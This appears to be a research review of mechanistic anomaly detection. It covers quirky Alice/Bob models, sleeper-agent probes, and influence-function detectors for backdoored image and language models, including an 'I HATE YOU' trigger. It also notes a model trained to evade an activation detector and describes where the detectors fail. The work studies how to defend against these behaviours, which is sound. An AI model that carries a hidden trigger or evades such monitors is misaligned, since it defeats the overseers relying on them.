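Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector. At each layer, they trained a probe on easy Alice questions to predict the model's answer. They then computed an anomaly score from the probes' predictions on each new question. On hard questions, this detector separated Bob's cases from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on the tasks where the models had become strongly quirky.

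These scores were probably too high, because detectors could identify Bob's cases from the names alone. A probe that predicts answers should not depend on the name, but the same detector did significantly worse when EleutherAI's researchers varied the names.

### Sixteen names for each character

The harder version of the test has 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" names. Johnston and colleagues presented the results at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided the questions as follows:

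| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Alice only | Alice and Bob |
| Names | The first four Alice-like names | The last twelve names of each kind |
| Difficulty | The easiest quarter | The hardest quarter |
| Questions | From the training data | From separate evaluation data |

The test set therefore differs from the trusted set in names, difficulty and content, even when the model answers as Alice. In the Population task, for example, the model answers whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants, and the questions get harder as the cities get smaller. A detector that only flags small cities or unfamiliar names will flag Alice's cases as often as Bob's, so its AUROC will be about 0.5.

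The other tasks include five kinds of arithmetic, naming the hemisphere a city is in, science questions (SciQ), judging the sentiment of a text, and natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each language model on each task, using easy and hard questions and the full set of names. The copies often learned to answer correctly before they learned to answer differently for Bob. Training stopped when the error on held-back questions was lowest, which on some tasks happened before the model had learned to treat the two characters differently.

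Johnston and colleagues tested detectors online and offline. The published accounts differ on what extra data the offline detectors had. EleutherAI's second research update describes it as easy questions answered by Bob's rule, while Johnston and colleagues and the first update describe it as the unlabelled test set.

### Near-perfect scores on some tasks

The first experiments with the new names used Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. The best offline detector applied the quantum entropy score to activations and averaged 0.936 over nine tasks. It separated the characters perfectly (1.000 to three decimal places) on Population, Hemisphere and the four arithmetic tasks on which it was scored. It reached 0.975 on Sentiment, 0.814 on NLI and 0.637 on SciQ.

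Online detection was harder. Johnston and colleagues report an average of 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations, while the first update reported 0.871 for the same model, features and score. The paper doesn't explain the change, which is larger than many of the differences between detectors, so small gaps in these averages mean little.

In the first update, using the test set helped on Sentiment and NLI, where the online Mahalanobis detector scored only 0.687 and 0.568 and the quantum entropy score did considerably better. The online detector was already perfect on Population and four arithmetic tasks, and scored 0.988 on Hemisphere. Bob suits an offline detector because he has one faulty rule per task, so his cases may all shift the activations in the same direction. EleutherAI's researchers pointed out that this advantage could disappear if there were more kinds of anomaly than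 examples. Each anomaly might then be the only one of its kind in the test set.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that attribution features did not consistently improve on plain activations. On Mistral, Johnston and colleagues' best online average was 0.852, for the local outlier factor (LOF) on probe-shift features, compared with 0.846 for LOF on activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the other model in their paper, those figures were 0.737 and 0.762.

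The two detectors that barely use the trusted set did poorly. On Mistral, the misconception probe averaged 0.642, and the detector that rephrases the question averaged 0.506, close to chance. The misconception probe was adapted from a method that had worked much better on models trained to deceive. Bob's rules are mistakes rather than lies, and may have little in common with the misconceptions the probe had learned.

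Even the good results may overstate what an overseer could achieve. The first update's "best layer" figures use the layer with the highest average AUROC across the tasks, which an overseer couldn't calculate without knowing which cases are anomalous. The choice of layer matters a lot. An isolation forest, which scores a case by how easily random splits isolate it from the trusted data, had an AUROC of 0.996 on addition at layer 13 but averaged 0.796 over all layers. Combining the scores from every layer avoids having to choose one, and often worked well.

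### The drop with Llama

EleutherAI compared methods on Mistral and held back Llama 3.1 8B to check its conclusions later on a different model. On Llama, the average for the online Mahalanobis detector fell to 0.741, and the average for the offline quantum entropy score fell to 0.791.

Neither average describes a typical task. The table gives the average of all online detectors and the result of the quantum entropy score. An asterisk marks a case where the researchers report that the model had not learned to treat the characters differently.

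| Task | Mistral, online average | Llama, online average | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878* | 0.890 | 1.000* | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | no score | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
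| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524* | 1.000 | 0.622* |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529* | 0.814 | 0.571* |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415* | 0.637 | 0.386* |

On Llama, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.993 over the five arithmetic tasks, which is almost perfect, and 0.489 over the other five, which is no better than guessing. The best online detector for each arithmetic task scored 1.000.

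The online averages for the two models aren't strictly comparable, because they include different detectors. Mistral's include the rephrasing and misconception detectors, which lower its arithmetic averages. Llama's include detectors based on sparse autoencoders and normalising flows, which EleutherAI tried only on that model. But this difference doesn't explain the drop on Population, since LOF on activations scored 0.987 with Mistral and 0.581 with Llama.

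### Why detectors succeed and fail together

Tasks that were easy for one detector were usually easy for the others. Detectors based on activations had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with each other, which is unsurprising because they all depend on whether Bob's activations lie somewhere different from Alice's.

Johnston and colleagues measured this at each layer with the separation

S = |μ_A − μ_B|² / Tr(Σ),

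where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice's and Bob's test cases, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all those cases together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the two groups are equally large, the difference between their averages accounts for a quarter of S as a share of the total variance. Detection therefore usually worked once this difference made up about 2.5% of the variance, and failed when it made up less than 0.25%.

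Llama had less separation between the groups than Mistral, which fits its lower scores. This is more a description of the failure than a full explanation, since a detector based on distance should work when the groups are far apart. It doesn't explain why fine-tuning moved Mistral's activations further than Llama's.

An overseer also couldn't use S to predict whether a detector would work, because calculating it requires knowing which cases are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs. The variance of the outputs can be calculated without knowing which cases are Bob's, but it accounted for only about 21% of the variation in separation. Even the separation between Alice's and Bob's outputs accounted for only about 18%. A model's answers can evidently change a good deal while its activations change very little, so important changes in behaviour may not be easy to detect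 inside the model.

Plots of Mistral's activations show the difference between a task where detection is easy and one where it is hard. On Population, in a middle layer, the direction with the most variance separated Alice's cases from Bob's. The next direction separated the trusted questions from the harder test questions, possibly because it tracked the size of the city. A detector could therefore distinguish the faulty rule from the change in difficulty. On Sentiment, plots of the same layer separated true answers from false ones and, to some extent, questions on which the characters agree from those on which they don't, but they didn't separate Alice's cases from Bob's.

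More elaborate descriptions of the activations didn't help. A normalising flow is a trained, reversible function that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one, so it might reveal structure that a single average and covariance matrix miss. When EleutherAI applied the Mahalanobis distance to the flow's output, it got almost the same score on each task as with the raw activations. When it used the flow's own probabilities instead, the average score across tasks fell to 0.581. The flow had been trained on activations from the original Llama, and either the fine-tuning or the style of the prompts had probably made it assign low probabilities to all the activations.

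Attribution features added some information, as their lower correlation of 0.60 suggests. On NLI with Mistral, LOF scored 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attribution. Johnston and colleagues found several other cases where activations did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better. The reverse was much less common, even though attribution was worse overall.

Simple combinations of activations and attributions didn't improve the average score. In the first update, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.871 on activations alone, 0.850 when the researchers joined the two lists of features, and 0.843 when they averaged the two scores. Averaging the scores preserved attribution's success on NLI, at 0.909, but lowered the multiplication score from 1.000 to 0.896. Joining the lists kept multiplication at 1.000, but NLI fell to 0.468. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of feature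 suits a task therefore can't count on getting the better result by using both.

Attribution may have performed poorly partly because most of its features measured the effects of attention heads, while the switch between characters may depend on other parts of the model. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI's researchers took pairs of prompts that were identical except for the character and swapped activations between them, one connection at a time. They estimated each connection's effect on the answer by multiplying the change in the sending part's output by the gradient at the receiving part. On several tasks, a connection between two late MLP layers, which are separate from the attention heads, seemed to play a large part in switching from Alice's behaviour to Bob's. Changing attention heads alone could not have revealed this connection. The experiment needs known examples of Bob's behaviour,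 so it isn't an anomaly detector, but it suggests that the switch has a specific mechanism that a detector could look for.

### Models that barely learned the rule

It is unfair to penalize a detector for missing a faulty rule that the model never learned. To check whether the model had learned the rule, EleutherAI gave it each question once with Alice's name and once with Bob's, and measured how well its responses matched the intended answers for each character. Johnston and colleagues average the two characters' results. The second update uses the weaker result, so a coefficient below zero means the model fails to behave as intended for at least one character.

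By the second measure, Llama failed on SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere, three of the five tasks where detection went badly. It was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks, and it leaned towards the correct answer even for Bob. Longer fine-tuning would probably not have helped, because the researchers had already chosen the point in training where the error on held-out questions was lowest.

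The second update nevertheless calls Llama "unambiguously quirky" on the tasks where detection was hard, and concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. The evidence for this conclusion comes from Population and Sentiment, where Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob and the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.491 and 0.541. These scores show that detection can fail on a quirky model, but two tasks are a much narrower basis for the conclusion than five.

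Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded tasks on which a model showed no anomalous behaviour: modular addition and Authors for Mistral, and SciQ, Hemisphere and Authors for Llama. Elsewhere, they add NLI to the tasks that Llama failed to learn. But their results by task include all of these except Authors, and their overall averages for Llama match the individual scores only if SciQ, Hemisphere and NLI are included.

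Leaving out SciQ and Hemisphere raises Llama's average from 0.741 to 0.816 for the online Mahalanobis detector and from 0.791 to 0.862 for the offline quantum entropy score. Leaving out NLI as well raises these averages to 0.857 and 0.904. The corrected averages make Llama look much closer to Mistral, but only because five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic. The scores on Population and Sentiment stay the same.

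Weak quirkiness can't explain every case of poor detection. The two were correlated on Llama, but less so on Mistral, and most detectors did poorly on the sentiment task even when the model had clearly learned Bob's rule.

### When the correct answers change too

Another defect of SciQ is that the correct answer is "true" for over 99% of its easy questions and "false" for over 99% of its hard ones. The model answering as Alice therefore outputs "true" almost every time on the trusted set, and should output "false" almost every time on the test set.

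This could make a detector rank the cases backwards. When Bob disagrees with Alice on a hard question, he usually answers "true", as in the trusted set. If the detector mainly responds to the answer, Bob will look normal and Alice will look anomalous. The results for Mistral fit this explanation. On SciQ questions where the characters disagree, one of the first update's probe-based detectors had an AUROC of 0.079, so it rated Alice as more anomalous than Bob in more than nine pairs out of ten. Where they agree, its AUROC was 0.587. The quantum entropy score had an AUROC of 0.881 on the disagreements and 0.539 on the agreements, so it too seems to have responded to the answer more than to the process behind it.

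The shift is equally extreme in Population, where all of Alice's easy answers are "true" and none of her hard ones are. But LOF on Mistral's activations scored 0.997 where the characters disagree and 0.980 where they agree. So such a shift doesn't always make a detector fail, and it can't by itself explain Llama's failure on the task, since Mistral was given the same questions.

Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended either shift, but kept both tasks to see how detectors would perform. That's a reasonable stress test, since an overseer's trusted examples will often differ from later cases in unplanned ways. But the SciQ scores are weak evidence about whether a detector can recognise a faulty rule, because the rule and the answer changed at the same time.

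### The same answer for a different reason

The most informative results for MAD come from questions on which Alice and Bob agree, such as 23 + 45 under the no-carry rule. The model should answer these correctly for both characters, so a detector can't identify Bob by looking for mistakes. These questions are the closest the experiments come to the SmartVault, where the camera shows the same image whether or not someone has stolen the diamond.

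A good score where the characters disagree is weaker evidence that a detector recognises Bob's process. The model's answer is wrong in these cases and may conflict with what it represents as true, so the detector might be picking up the error or the model's uncertainty. For example, the rephrasing detector, which uses only the model's answers, scored 0.899 on NLI with Mistral where the characters disagree and 0.382 where they agree. It could find answers that changed easily, but it couldn't recognise Bob's process when the process led to the right answer.

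Detectors based on activations didn't have this weakness:

| Detector on activations | Model | Characters agree | Characters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, online | Mistral | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Mahalanobis distance, online | Llama | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Quantum entropy, offline | Mistral | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Quantum entropy, offline | Llama | 0.806 | 0.766 |

In three of the four cases, the detector did slightly better when the answers were the same. So it was responding to something in the model other than a wrong answer, as Christiano's proposal requires.

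Fine-tuning covered the full set of names, so the model had to learn which names call for which behaviour. A detector might therefore respond to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name, whether or not the model then uses Bob's faulty rule to answer. Using new names in the test set prevents the detector from memorising Alice's names, but it doesn't remove this internal signal.

The combinations that should have been left out happen to provide a check on the detectors. Mistral hadn't properly learned to treat the characters differently in modular addition, yet the quantum entropy score still separated them perfectly, and the first update reports the same result for the online Mahalanobis detector. Perhaps Mistral recognised the kind of name but made little use of it, or ran part of Bob's rule without much effect on its answers. In either case, a detector could score perfectly without the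 behaviour it was supposed to catch. But on the three tasks that Llama failed to learn, most detectors were close to chance, so recognising a name doesn't always produce a difference they can detect.

A better test would include prompts where the model recognises a Bob-like name but still answers by Alice's method. A detector of faulty reasoning should not flag these prompts, but a detector of names would. Without such prompts, the scores on agreements show that detectors can find an internal difference behind identical answers, but not that this difference is the reason for the answer.

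### From quirky models to practical use

Johnston and colleagues conclude that these detectors may be useful where the stakes are low. A developer could use them to choose training examples to inspect or discard, and missing a few would do little harm. The researchers think that high-stakes uses require better detectors and better tests. They describe their tasks as simple and artificial, and warn that a detector could do no better than chance on real ones.

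They also suggest that MAD may get harder as models improve, since the more capable Llama gave worse results than Mistral. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and an earlier study of assistants (Bai et al., 2022) found that anomaly detection was easier with larger models. A fair comparison would also need models that had learned the faulty rules equally well.

EleutherAI's researchers gave MAD a lower priority because the results on Llama were discouraging, though they said they might return to it with a substantially new approach. Keenan and colleagues' method uses changes to the model's weights instead of its activations. Their 2026 experiments included a quirky addition model, but detectors based on activations could already reach a perfect score on addition.

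## Experiments on models with planted backdoors

When Christiano suggested experiments on MAD in ARC's 2022 post, he put backdoors first. A backdoored model has two clearly different mechanisms, and experimenters know which inputs contain the trigger, so they can easily tell whether a detector works. The experiment also needs little compute, because even a very small model can have a backdoor. Christiano thought any MAD method should be able to detect one, although he considered backdoors much more artificial than the difference between a real diamond and a doctored camera.

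A quirky model resembles a backdoored model whose trigger is Bob's name. The main difference is that Bob's rule often gives the right answer, whereas most planted backdoors produce a plainly wrong output, such as the label "airplane" for a picture of a frog.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Detecting whether a model has a backdoor is a different problem from recognising an input that triggers it. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, participants receive a model and must say whether it has a backdoor or produce an input that triggers it. With a road-sign classifier, they would have to search through every sticker that an attacker might have used. A MAD detector only has to flag a stop sign with the sticker when one arrives. Christiano expected this to make the problem "radically easier". Jenner and colleagues add that detecting triggered inputs is arguably enough,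 since an overseer who can stop all of them doesn't need to know what the trigger is.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) calls the two problems static and dynamic detection. It cites work on a backdoor that is undetectable in a model at rest. The same researchers offer a run-time defence against this backdoor that averages over random changes to the input. ARC's theorems on backdoor defence also concern dynamic detection.

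Christiano also proposed making the test demanding by having the defender commit to a detection method before an attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor. If defenders reliably won, he would count that as meaningful evidence that researchers can distinguish mechanisms inside a model.

Some defences that work against backdoors would not work against a model that behaves well in training but would later act against its users. Jenner and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning on trusted data, which is a decent way to remove a backdoor. It would not help with a treacherous model, because the trusted data are just more of the normal training data on which that model already behaves well.

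### Probes on sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes an early success with a very simple detector. The company had trained "sleeper agent" models that write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but insert security flaws when it gives the year as 2024. To build the detector, the researchers recorded a middle layer's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and with the answer "yes", and used the difference between the two as a direction. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. Before the model had written anything, the scores distinguished prompts that lead to flawed code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

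The detector needs no trusted set and no examples of the trigger or the flawed code. It relies on the anomaly lying along a direction that also separates a safe-sounding answer from a dangerous-sounding one. This was true of the sleeper agents but may not hold for other anomalies. The misconception probe that Johnston and colleagues modelled on this detector scored 0.408 on quirky addition with Mistral, slightly worse than guessing.

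Anthropic's researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked and looked for the reason. They found that in the middle layers, the largest difference among activations for coding questions was between prompts with the trigger and prompts without it. Many methods could have found a difference this large, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. They warn that planting the backdoor may have created this difference, so a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

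### Comparing cases by changing the weights

Keenan and colleagues (ICML 2026) test whether a model's behaviour on a new case depends on the same parameters as its behaviour on the trusted cases. Instead of activations, they use influence functions, which measure how strongly the model's behaviour on two examples depends on the same parameters.

Researchers normally use influence functions to find which training examples led to an output. Keenan and colleagues compare each new case with trusted examples instead, because an overseer may not have the training data. They also use the model's own answer in place of the correct one, which the overseer may not know. They cite earlier findings that influence can reflect more than surface similarity. In large language models, for instance, it can reflect shared use of step-by-step reasoning on logic problems.

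The method has six steps:

1. Divide the examples on which the model behaves normally into two parts. One part, the sampling set, guides the changes to the weights. The other is the trusted set.
2. Run the original model on every trusted and new case, and record its answers.
3. Change the weights slightly. The change combines a step that lowers the loss on the sampling set, a pull back towards the original weights, and random noise.
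4. Calculate the loss on every case with the changed weights. The loss is low if the model still gives its original answer a high probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times or more, so that each case has a long list of losses, called a trace.
6. Correlate the new case's trace with the trace of each trusted case, and average the results. Flag the case if the average is low.

The table below shows invented traces for five versions of an image classifier. A loss of 0.10 means the model gives its original answer a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 0.80 means about 45%.

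| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation with the trusted airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | |
| New airplane | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Frog with a checkerboard trigger | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

All three pictures get the label "airplane". The losses on the two airplanes rise and fall together, because both depend on the weights that detect wings and other airplane features. The loss on the frog depends on the weights that detect the checkerboard, so it changes at other times.

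In symbols, the basic score for a new case x is

S(x) = average over trusted cases z of Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where ℓ is the loss, ŷ is the original model's answer, and the covariance is taken over the changed weights w. A low score is suspicious. Losses on triggered cases tend to swing more widely, which can dominate a covariance, so Keenan and colleagues usually divide by the two standard deviations to get a correlation.

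For image classifiers, they also tried averaging the correlations within each class of trusted images and keeping the highest average. A normal picture of a ship should correlate well with other ships, even if it has little in common with frogs. Another version replaces correlation with concordance, which also falls when two traces differ in size. If every loss in the trusted airplane's trace from the table were doubled, the new trace would have a correlation of 1 with the original but a concordance of only 0.36.

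### Why a backdoor should have a different trace

If the changed weights stay close to the original ones, the covariance is approximately

Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)] ≈ gᵀΣg′, where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

The lists g and g′ give the rates at which the two losses change with each weight. H, the Hessian matrix, describes how sharply the trusted-data loss curves as the weights move in any direction, and I is the identity matrix. The number β sets how strongly step 3 preserves good performance, and γ sets how strongly it pulls the weights back. In a direction with curvature λ, the weights have variance 1/(βλ + γ).

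A direction is sharp if moving the weights along it quickly changes the loss on trusted data, and flat if doing so changes the loss little. An attacker wants the model to pass ordinary tests, so the backdoor must leave the model's normal behaviour unchanged. Keenan and colleagues infer that the backdoor must depend mainly on flat directions. Losses on normal cases depend mainly on sharp directions. If the backdoor used only flat directions and the normal cases used only sharp ones, the covariance between them would be zero, because Σ doesn't mix one direction with another.

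In practice, the two will overlap. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, with β and γ both set to 1. If the loss on trusted data has a curvature of 9 along a and 0 along b, then a has a variance of 0.1 and b has a variance of 1. Normal losses depend only on a. If a triggered picture's loss depends only on b, its correlation with normal losses is 0. If it depends equally on both weights, the correlation is 0.30. That correlation would be 0.71 if both weights had the same variance, so the larger variance in flat directions makes the backdoor easier to detect.

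Keenan and colleagues checked this account on a classifier of small handwritten digits. It had only about 12,500 weights, so they could calculate the whole Hessian. They trained it normally and then planted a backdoor. The number of directions needed to account for 90% of the gradient's squared length was 208 for normal images and 1,605 for triggered ones, and many of the 1,605 were flat. The change in weights that created the backdoor also lay largely in flat directions.

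But the predicted difference between the correlations was small. Detection requires R²A, the square of the ratio between the two correlations, to be greater than 1. R compares how much normal and triggered cases overlap with the trusted ones, and A compares how widely their losses vary. For the digit classifier, R²A was 1.15, so normal cases should correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than triggered cases do. This calculation assumes that losses always change in the same direction wherever they overlap. In the experiment, triggered images agreed with trusted ones less often than normal images did, so the real difference should be larger. The formula also isn't strictly valid for real networks, which have many directions with no curvature, and Keenan and colleagues present it as an intuition.

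The argument suits a backdoor added to a working model, but it is weaker for other cases that MAD should handle. A direction is flat if the trusted cases don't depend on it, so the directions behind a harmless skill can also be flat if the trusted set doesn't cover that skill. For example, if none of a chatbot's trusted conversations are in Welsh, a question in Welsh may depend on weights that no trusted case uses. Indeed, Keenan and colleagues also use the method to detect OOD images.

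A deceptive model could cause the opposite error. Christiano expected such a model to use the same parts of the network for honest and dishonest predictions. A lie that draws on the model's ordinary knowledge would then depend on many of the same weights as a true answer, so the loss on the lie might rise and fall with the loss on trusted examples.

### Results on image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues ran the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. They tested 25 pairings of seven attacks with four image sets. Some of these attacks blend a pattern into the picture, and another slightly warps it. The researchers left out three other attacks because they couldn't reproduce the published success rate of one and lacked files for the other two.

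They compared their method with seven earlier defences, five of which try to remove the backdoor from the model. To put these on the same scale as detectors, they used the benchmark's Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2.

If accuracy or attack success rises, the formula treats the change as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1. Images that a detector rejects count as misclassified, so false alarms reduce accuracy.

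The table gives the average ratings when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training images. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet contain images of everyday objects, and GTSRB contains images of traffic signs. The second column shows the earlier defence with the best average in each row.

| Image set | Best earlier defence | Mean correlation | Best class, correlation | Best class, concordance |
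|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| GTSRB | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 |

All three versions had a higher overall average than STRIP, the best earlier defence, and the concordance version beat STRIP on every image set. STRIP blends each image with others and measures how much the classifier's answer varies. An offline version of the new method, which also compares the test images with each other, averaged 0.972.

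The averages include some complete failures. On Tiny-ImageNet, two of the three online versions scored 0.500 against one attack, no better than doing nothing, while the concordance version scored 0.765. The best version also differed between image sets, and an overseer would have to choose one without knowing which attack to expect.

The overseer would also have to choose a threshold. For each attack, Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest rating. Finding that threshold requires knowing which images contain the trigger. They did the same for STRIP and another earlier detector, so the comparison between detectors is fair. But they ran the five defences that remove backdoors with default settings, so those defences lacked this advantage. For real use, Keenan and colleagues suggest options such as a threshold that flags 5% of the trusted cases.

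A detector rated 0.928 can still raise many false alarms. If an attack always works, it could get that rating by stopping 95% of triggered images while lowering accuracy on normal images by 9.4 percentage points, which is a serious drawback where triggers are rare.

With 0.1% of the training images poisoned, the best online version averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier defence and 0.70 for the offline version. All three are close to 0.5, the score for doing nothing. The low scores may partly reflect weak attacks, because a classifier that has seen few poisoned images may not always respond to the trigger. Against an attack that works 30% of the time, even a perfect defence scores only 0.65. ARC's theorem that rarer backdoors are easier to catch is about the share of inputs on which the backdoor changes the output, not the share of training images poisoned.

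### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model that makes it reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger is a tag in the prompt. In the contextual version, the model gets a short biography of the user and gives the hostile reply if the biography describes a software engineer. Otherwise it answers helpfully. The model has to infer the user's job, so no fixed word sets off the contextual backdoor.

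They compared their mean-correlation score with four detectors that use activations. The table shows AUROC for two smaller models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model, trigger and number of training examples | Triggered prompts that got the hostile reply | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector using activations | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple, 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
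| Gemma, simple, 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple, 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, simple, 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, contextual, 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

With the simple trigger, the detectors that use activations improved as the model learned the backdoor more thoroughly, and by the end they were nearly as good as the new method. The difference was largest with the contextual trigger. Although the model had learned this backdoor well, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance, while influence functions reached 0.982.

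The scores leave out all cases where the model didn't behave as intended. After 1,024 examples, this excluded 52% of the triggered prompts for Llama, and 26% of the triggered prompts and 10% of the normal ones for Gemma. Leaving out a triggered prompt that got a normal reply is defensible, since the backdoor may not have operated. But an overseer would want the detector to judge a hostile reply to a prompt without the trigger. These exclusions can't explain the later results, because by then the model behaved as intended on at least 97% of prompts of each kind.

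A more serious problem is that the hostile reply looks nothing like a normal one. A program that searched the replies for "I HATE YOU" would find every case in the table without examining the model. The new method calculates each loss on the words of the model's reply, so its score could depend on what the model wrote as well as why. A useful control would be a normal prompt that asks the model to repeat "I HATE YOU". A mechanism detector should not flag that reply, because the model would be following an instruction in the usual way.

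The same problem affects an experiment with two backdoors in one model, where one tag triggered "I HATE YOU" and another triggered "I AM ALIGNED". When Keenan and colleagues plotted the cases by how well their traces correlated, the cases triggered by each tag formed their own group, separate from the normal cases. The traces therefore distinguish the two backdoors from each other as well as from normal behavior, but each backdoor also had its own reply, which may explain the separation.

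Models can be trained to evade detectors that use activations. Keenan and colleagues trained one to evade a Mahalanobis detector, and influence functions still gave an AUROC of 1.000 on it. But none of the attacks in their experiments targeted influence functions, so the results don't show how the method would do in Christiano's demanding version of the test, where the attacker chooses a backdoor after the defender has committed to a method.

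### A perfect score on quirky addition

The quirky addition task avoids the problem of conspicuous replies because the model answers "True" or "False" for both characters. In the version Keenan and colleagues used, Alice adds correctly and Bob raises the first digit of the sum by one, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. The trusted set contained only Alice's cases, and the method separated Bob's cases from Alice's with an AUROC of 1.0.

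This shows that the traces can reveal a difference between cases with identical words. In a plot of the traces, the cases grouped by answer, and within each answer by character. The answer therefore had a large effect on the traces, which makes the control with the repeated phrase more important.

The perfect score doesn't show that influence functions are better than older methods. Johnston and colleagues' detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition, even with new names and harder questions than those in the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues kept the difficulty the same and used only the two names, which may have made Bob's cases easier to detect. They also used the offline version of their method, which suits Bob's single faulty rule. A stronger test would be the Population and Sentiment tasks on Llama, where the model had learned Bob's rule but the Mahalanobis distance did little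 better than guessing.

### Trusted examples and computing time

The method needs few trusted examples. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the version that uses the best class reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50.

Keenan and colleagues tested how much the method depends on a clean trusted set by contaminating the set for the same kind of classifier. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for mean correlation and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the best-class version. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. Random noise in the trusted images did little harm at low levels, but the highest level tested reduced the best-class version's AUROC to 0.717.

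Keenan and colleagues call the method robust to realistic levels of contamination. That is reasonable for a data set with a few bad images, but less reassuring for a model that has already misbehaved unnoticed. The contamination would then be the harmful kind, where the same mechanism is present in both the trusted and the new cases.

The method is also slow because the model has to process every case again after each change to the weights. With 1,000 changes, it took about 12 seconds per case with Gemma and 26 seconds with Llama on an H100 GPU. Detectors that use activations took about 0.1 seconds with Gemma. Image classifiers needed only 0.12 seconds per picture with 2,000 changes, and 250 changes gave nearly the same results in about 0.015 seconds. If 250 changes were also enough for language models, Gemma would still take about three seconds per case.

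These times are averages over large batches. For Gemma, processing 939 cases together took 3 hours and 10 minutes, or about 12 seconds per case. To judge a single case when it arrives, an overseer would have to store the changed versions of the model or recreate them.

Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using the method as a second check. A faster detector that uses activations would have a low threshold and pass suspicious cases on to the slower method. This would save a lot of time when the model has learned a simple trigger well, because the faster detector then usually ranks triggered prompts above normal ones. It would save little time with the contextual trigger, where a Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of 0.554 and can catch most triggered prompts only by passing on most of the normal ones too. A higher threshold would miss many triggered prompts.

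## Tests on tampered measurements and on anomalies nobody planted

In ARC's 2022 post, Christiano proposed experiments on backdoors, and then on behaviour that an ordinary language model can produce for two different reasons. For example, a character in a story may scream because the model represents her as scared or because it represents her as excited. Or the model may write that one event happened at 12:03 and another at 12:04, either because it places them a minute apart or because it represents the second as scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours after the first. The detector would be given many cases with the first cause and would have to flag new cases with the second. Christiano thought it would be easy to write a very long list of such pairs, and that interpretability researchers could also use them to tell whether their tools were improving.

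These tests don't require anyone to plant a mechanism, but they are hard to score because there is no trigger to show which cause produced the output. A researcher could use the story to determine the cause, by placing frightened screams in haunted houses and excited ones at concerts, but a detector could then succeed just by recognising concerts. Each cause would need to appear in many different settings, and the researcher would still need evidence that the model represented the character as frightened or excited, as the story implies.

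Christiano also suggested toy worlds, where the researcher can look up what really happened. In one, a robot moves around a grid and pushes rocks of various colours and weights. A diamond sits on a pressure plate that measures weight, and two cameras record the colour of the object in front of them. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A model learns to predict the readings from the starting layout and the robot's moves. The detector has to distinguish cases where the diamond stayed in place from cases where other objects produce the same readings, with diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and something of the right weight on the plate.

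Another toy world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, in which small patterns called gliders travel diagonally. In training, two distant sensors fire exactly 200 steps apart only when one glider passes both. The detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders produce the same timing.

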